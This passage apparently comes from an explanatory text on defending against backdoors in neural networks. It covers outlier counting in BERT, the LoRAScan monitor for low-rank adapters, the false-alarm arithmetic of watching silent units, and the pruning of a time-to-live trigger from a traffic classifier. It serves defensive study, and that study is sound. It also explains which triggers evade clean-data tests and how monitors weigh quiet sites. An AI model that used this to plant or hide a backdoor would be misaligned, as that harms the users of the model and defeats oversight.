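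The tests covered four kinds of trigger on four datasets, including triggers that change only a text's style or sentence structure. Given one triggered and one clean text, the method rated the triggered one as more suspicious 95.80% of the time on average, compared with 86.09% for the best of three earlier methods. The method's weakest result was 85.37%, for a sentence-structure trigger.

The defender sets the threshold by choosing what share of clean texts to flag. Yi and colleagues suggest a high rate, such as 20%, because the model still answers flagged texts. Their method first pulls each unusual output back into a range learned from clean texts. They choose these ranges so that accuracy on clean texts falls only slightly, for instance by less than 3%.

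Counting abnormal outputs works best if the trigger affects many units. The standard version of BERT has 12 blocks with 768 outputs each, or 9,216 in total. If clean outputs follow a normal distribution, about 25 of them will be abnormal on a typical clean text. A backdoor with one unit per block would add only 12, even if the trigger pushed each of those units a hundred standard deviations from its mean, because the count ignores the size of the deviation.

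Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, take the size into account and concentrate on the quietest parts of the network. Their method protects users of low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of extra weights that people download to specialise a language model. An adapter adds its weights at many sites in the model. At each site, one small matrix compresses the incoming signal to a few numbers, and another expands them again. LoRAScan measures the size of the compressed signal at every token of the prompt and computes

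s = M × ln(1 + M/m)

where M is the largest value in the prompt and m is the average. The score is high when a strong signal is concentrated in a few tokens. In a 100-token prompt with a signal of 1 at every token, s is 0.7. If the signal rises to 10 everywhere, s is 6.9, and if it rises to 10 at only one token, s is 23.

Before anyone uses the adapter, LoRAScan computes these scores on a small set of clean prompts and keeps the 5% of sites whose scores vary least. For each new prompt, it expresses each kept site's score in standard deviations from its clean mean and averages the results. It rejects the prompt if the average is far above the normal range.

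A quiet site makes the trigger easier to see because the same jump is larger relative to the site's normal variation. A jump of 3 is six standard deviations at a site with a standard deviation of 0.5, but only one at a site with a standard deviation of 3. Suppose an adapter has 100 independent sites, and the trigger causes a jump of six standard deviations at five quiet sites and no change at the others. Averaged over all 100 sites, the jump is 0.3 standard deviations and the normal variation is 0.1, a ratio of 3. Averaged over only the five quiet sites, the jump is 6 standard deviations and the normal variation is about 0.45, a ratio of 13. Silence on clean data therefore helps this kind of monitor, even though it defeats tests that look only at clean outputs.

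Obidov and colleagues tested 75 backdoored adapters for five families of language models. LoRAScan rejected 98.49% of triggered prompts, with what they describe as a small error rate on clean ones. Even a small error rate matters when triggers are rare. If a service receives a million prompts a day and ten contain the trigger, a monitor that wrongly rejects 1% of clean prompts will turn away about 10,000 of them to stop those ten.

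Monitoring many silent units can also cause false alarms. Suppose a defender raises an alarm whenever any of 1,000 units that stayed at zero on 10,000 clean images becomes active. Each unit could still have a true activation rate of up to 0.03% on clean images. If all of them did, and they activated independently, about 26% of clean images would set off an alarm. A defender can measure the actual false-alarm rate on a fresh set of clean images before relying on the alarm.

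### Using recorded triggers

A defender who has data that already contain the trigger can trace the pathway and cut it. Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, tested this on a neural network that classifies records of internet traffic as benign or malicious. The trigger was a value of 66 for time-to-live, which limits how many steps a packet can take across a computer network. In each clean record, the maximum time-to-live was between 62 and 64. The researchers planted the trigger in 1% of the data and relabelled the malicious records in that 1% as benign.

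For a given set of active ReLU units, the network's score is a constant plus a weighted sum of the input features. The method computes how much each feature contributes to this sum for each record and groups records with similar contributions. The records the network classified as benign formed two main groups. Time-to-live accounted for the largest difference between them, and it was 66 in all 3,233 records of the smaller group.

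Høyheim and colleagues then identified the paths through active units that the smaller group used most often, and deleted the weights that connected time-to-live to those paths.

| Accuracy on malicious traffic | Before deletion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Without the trigger | 91.34% | 90.91% |
| With the trigger | 5.19% | 90.91% |

In a second experiment, the trigger consisted of the highest and lowest time-to-live values in each record. Accuracy on triggered malicious traffic rose from 0% to 90.48%.

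The method needs enough triggered records to form a group, and a company that downloads a finished network usually doesn't have them. Both experiments used the same dataset, and the researchers planted the backdoors themselves. The grouping can't distinguish a backdoor from a clean network's excessive reliance on one feature, so an analyst who knows the field has to decide whether a pattern such as the value of 66 makes sense.
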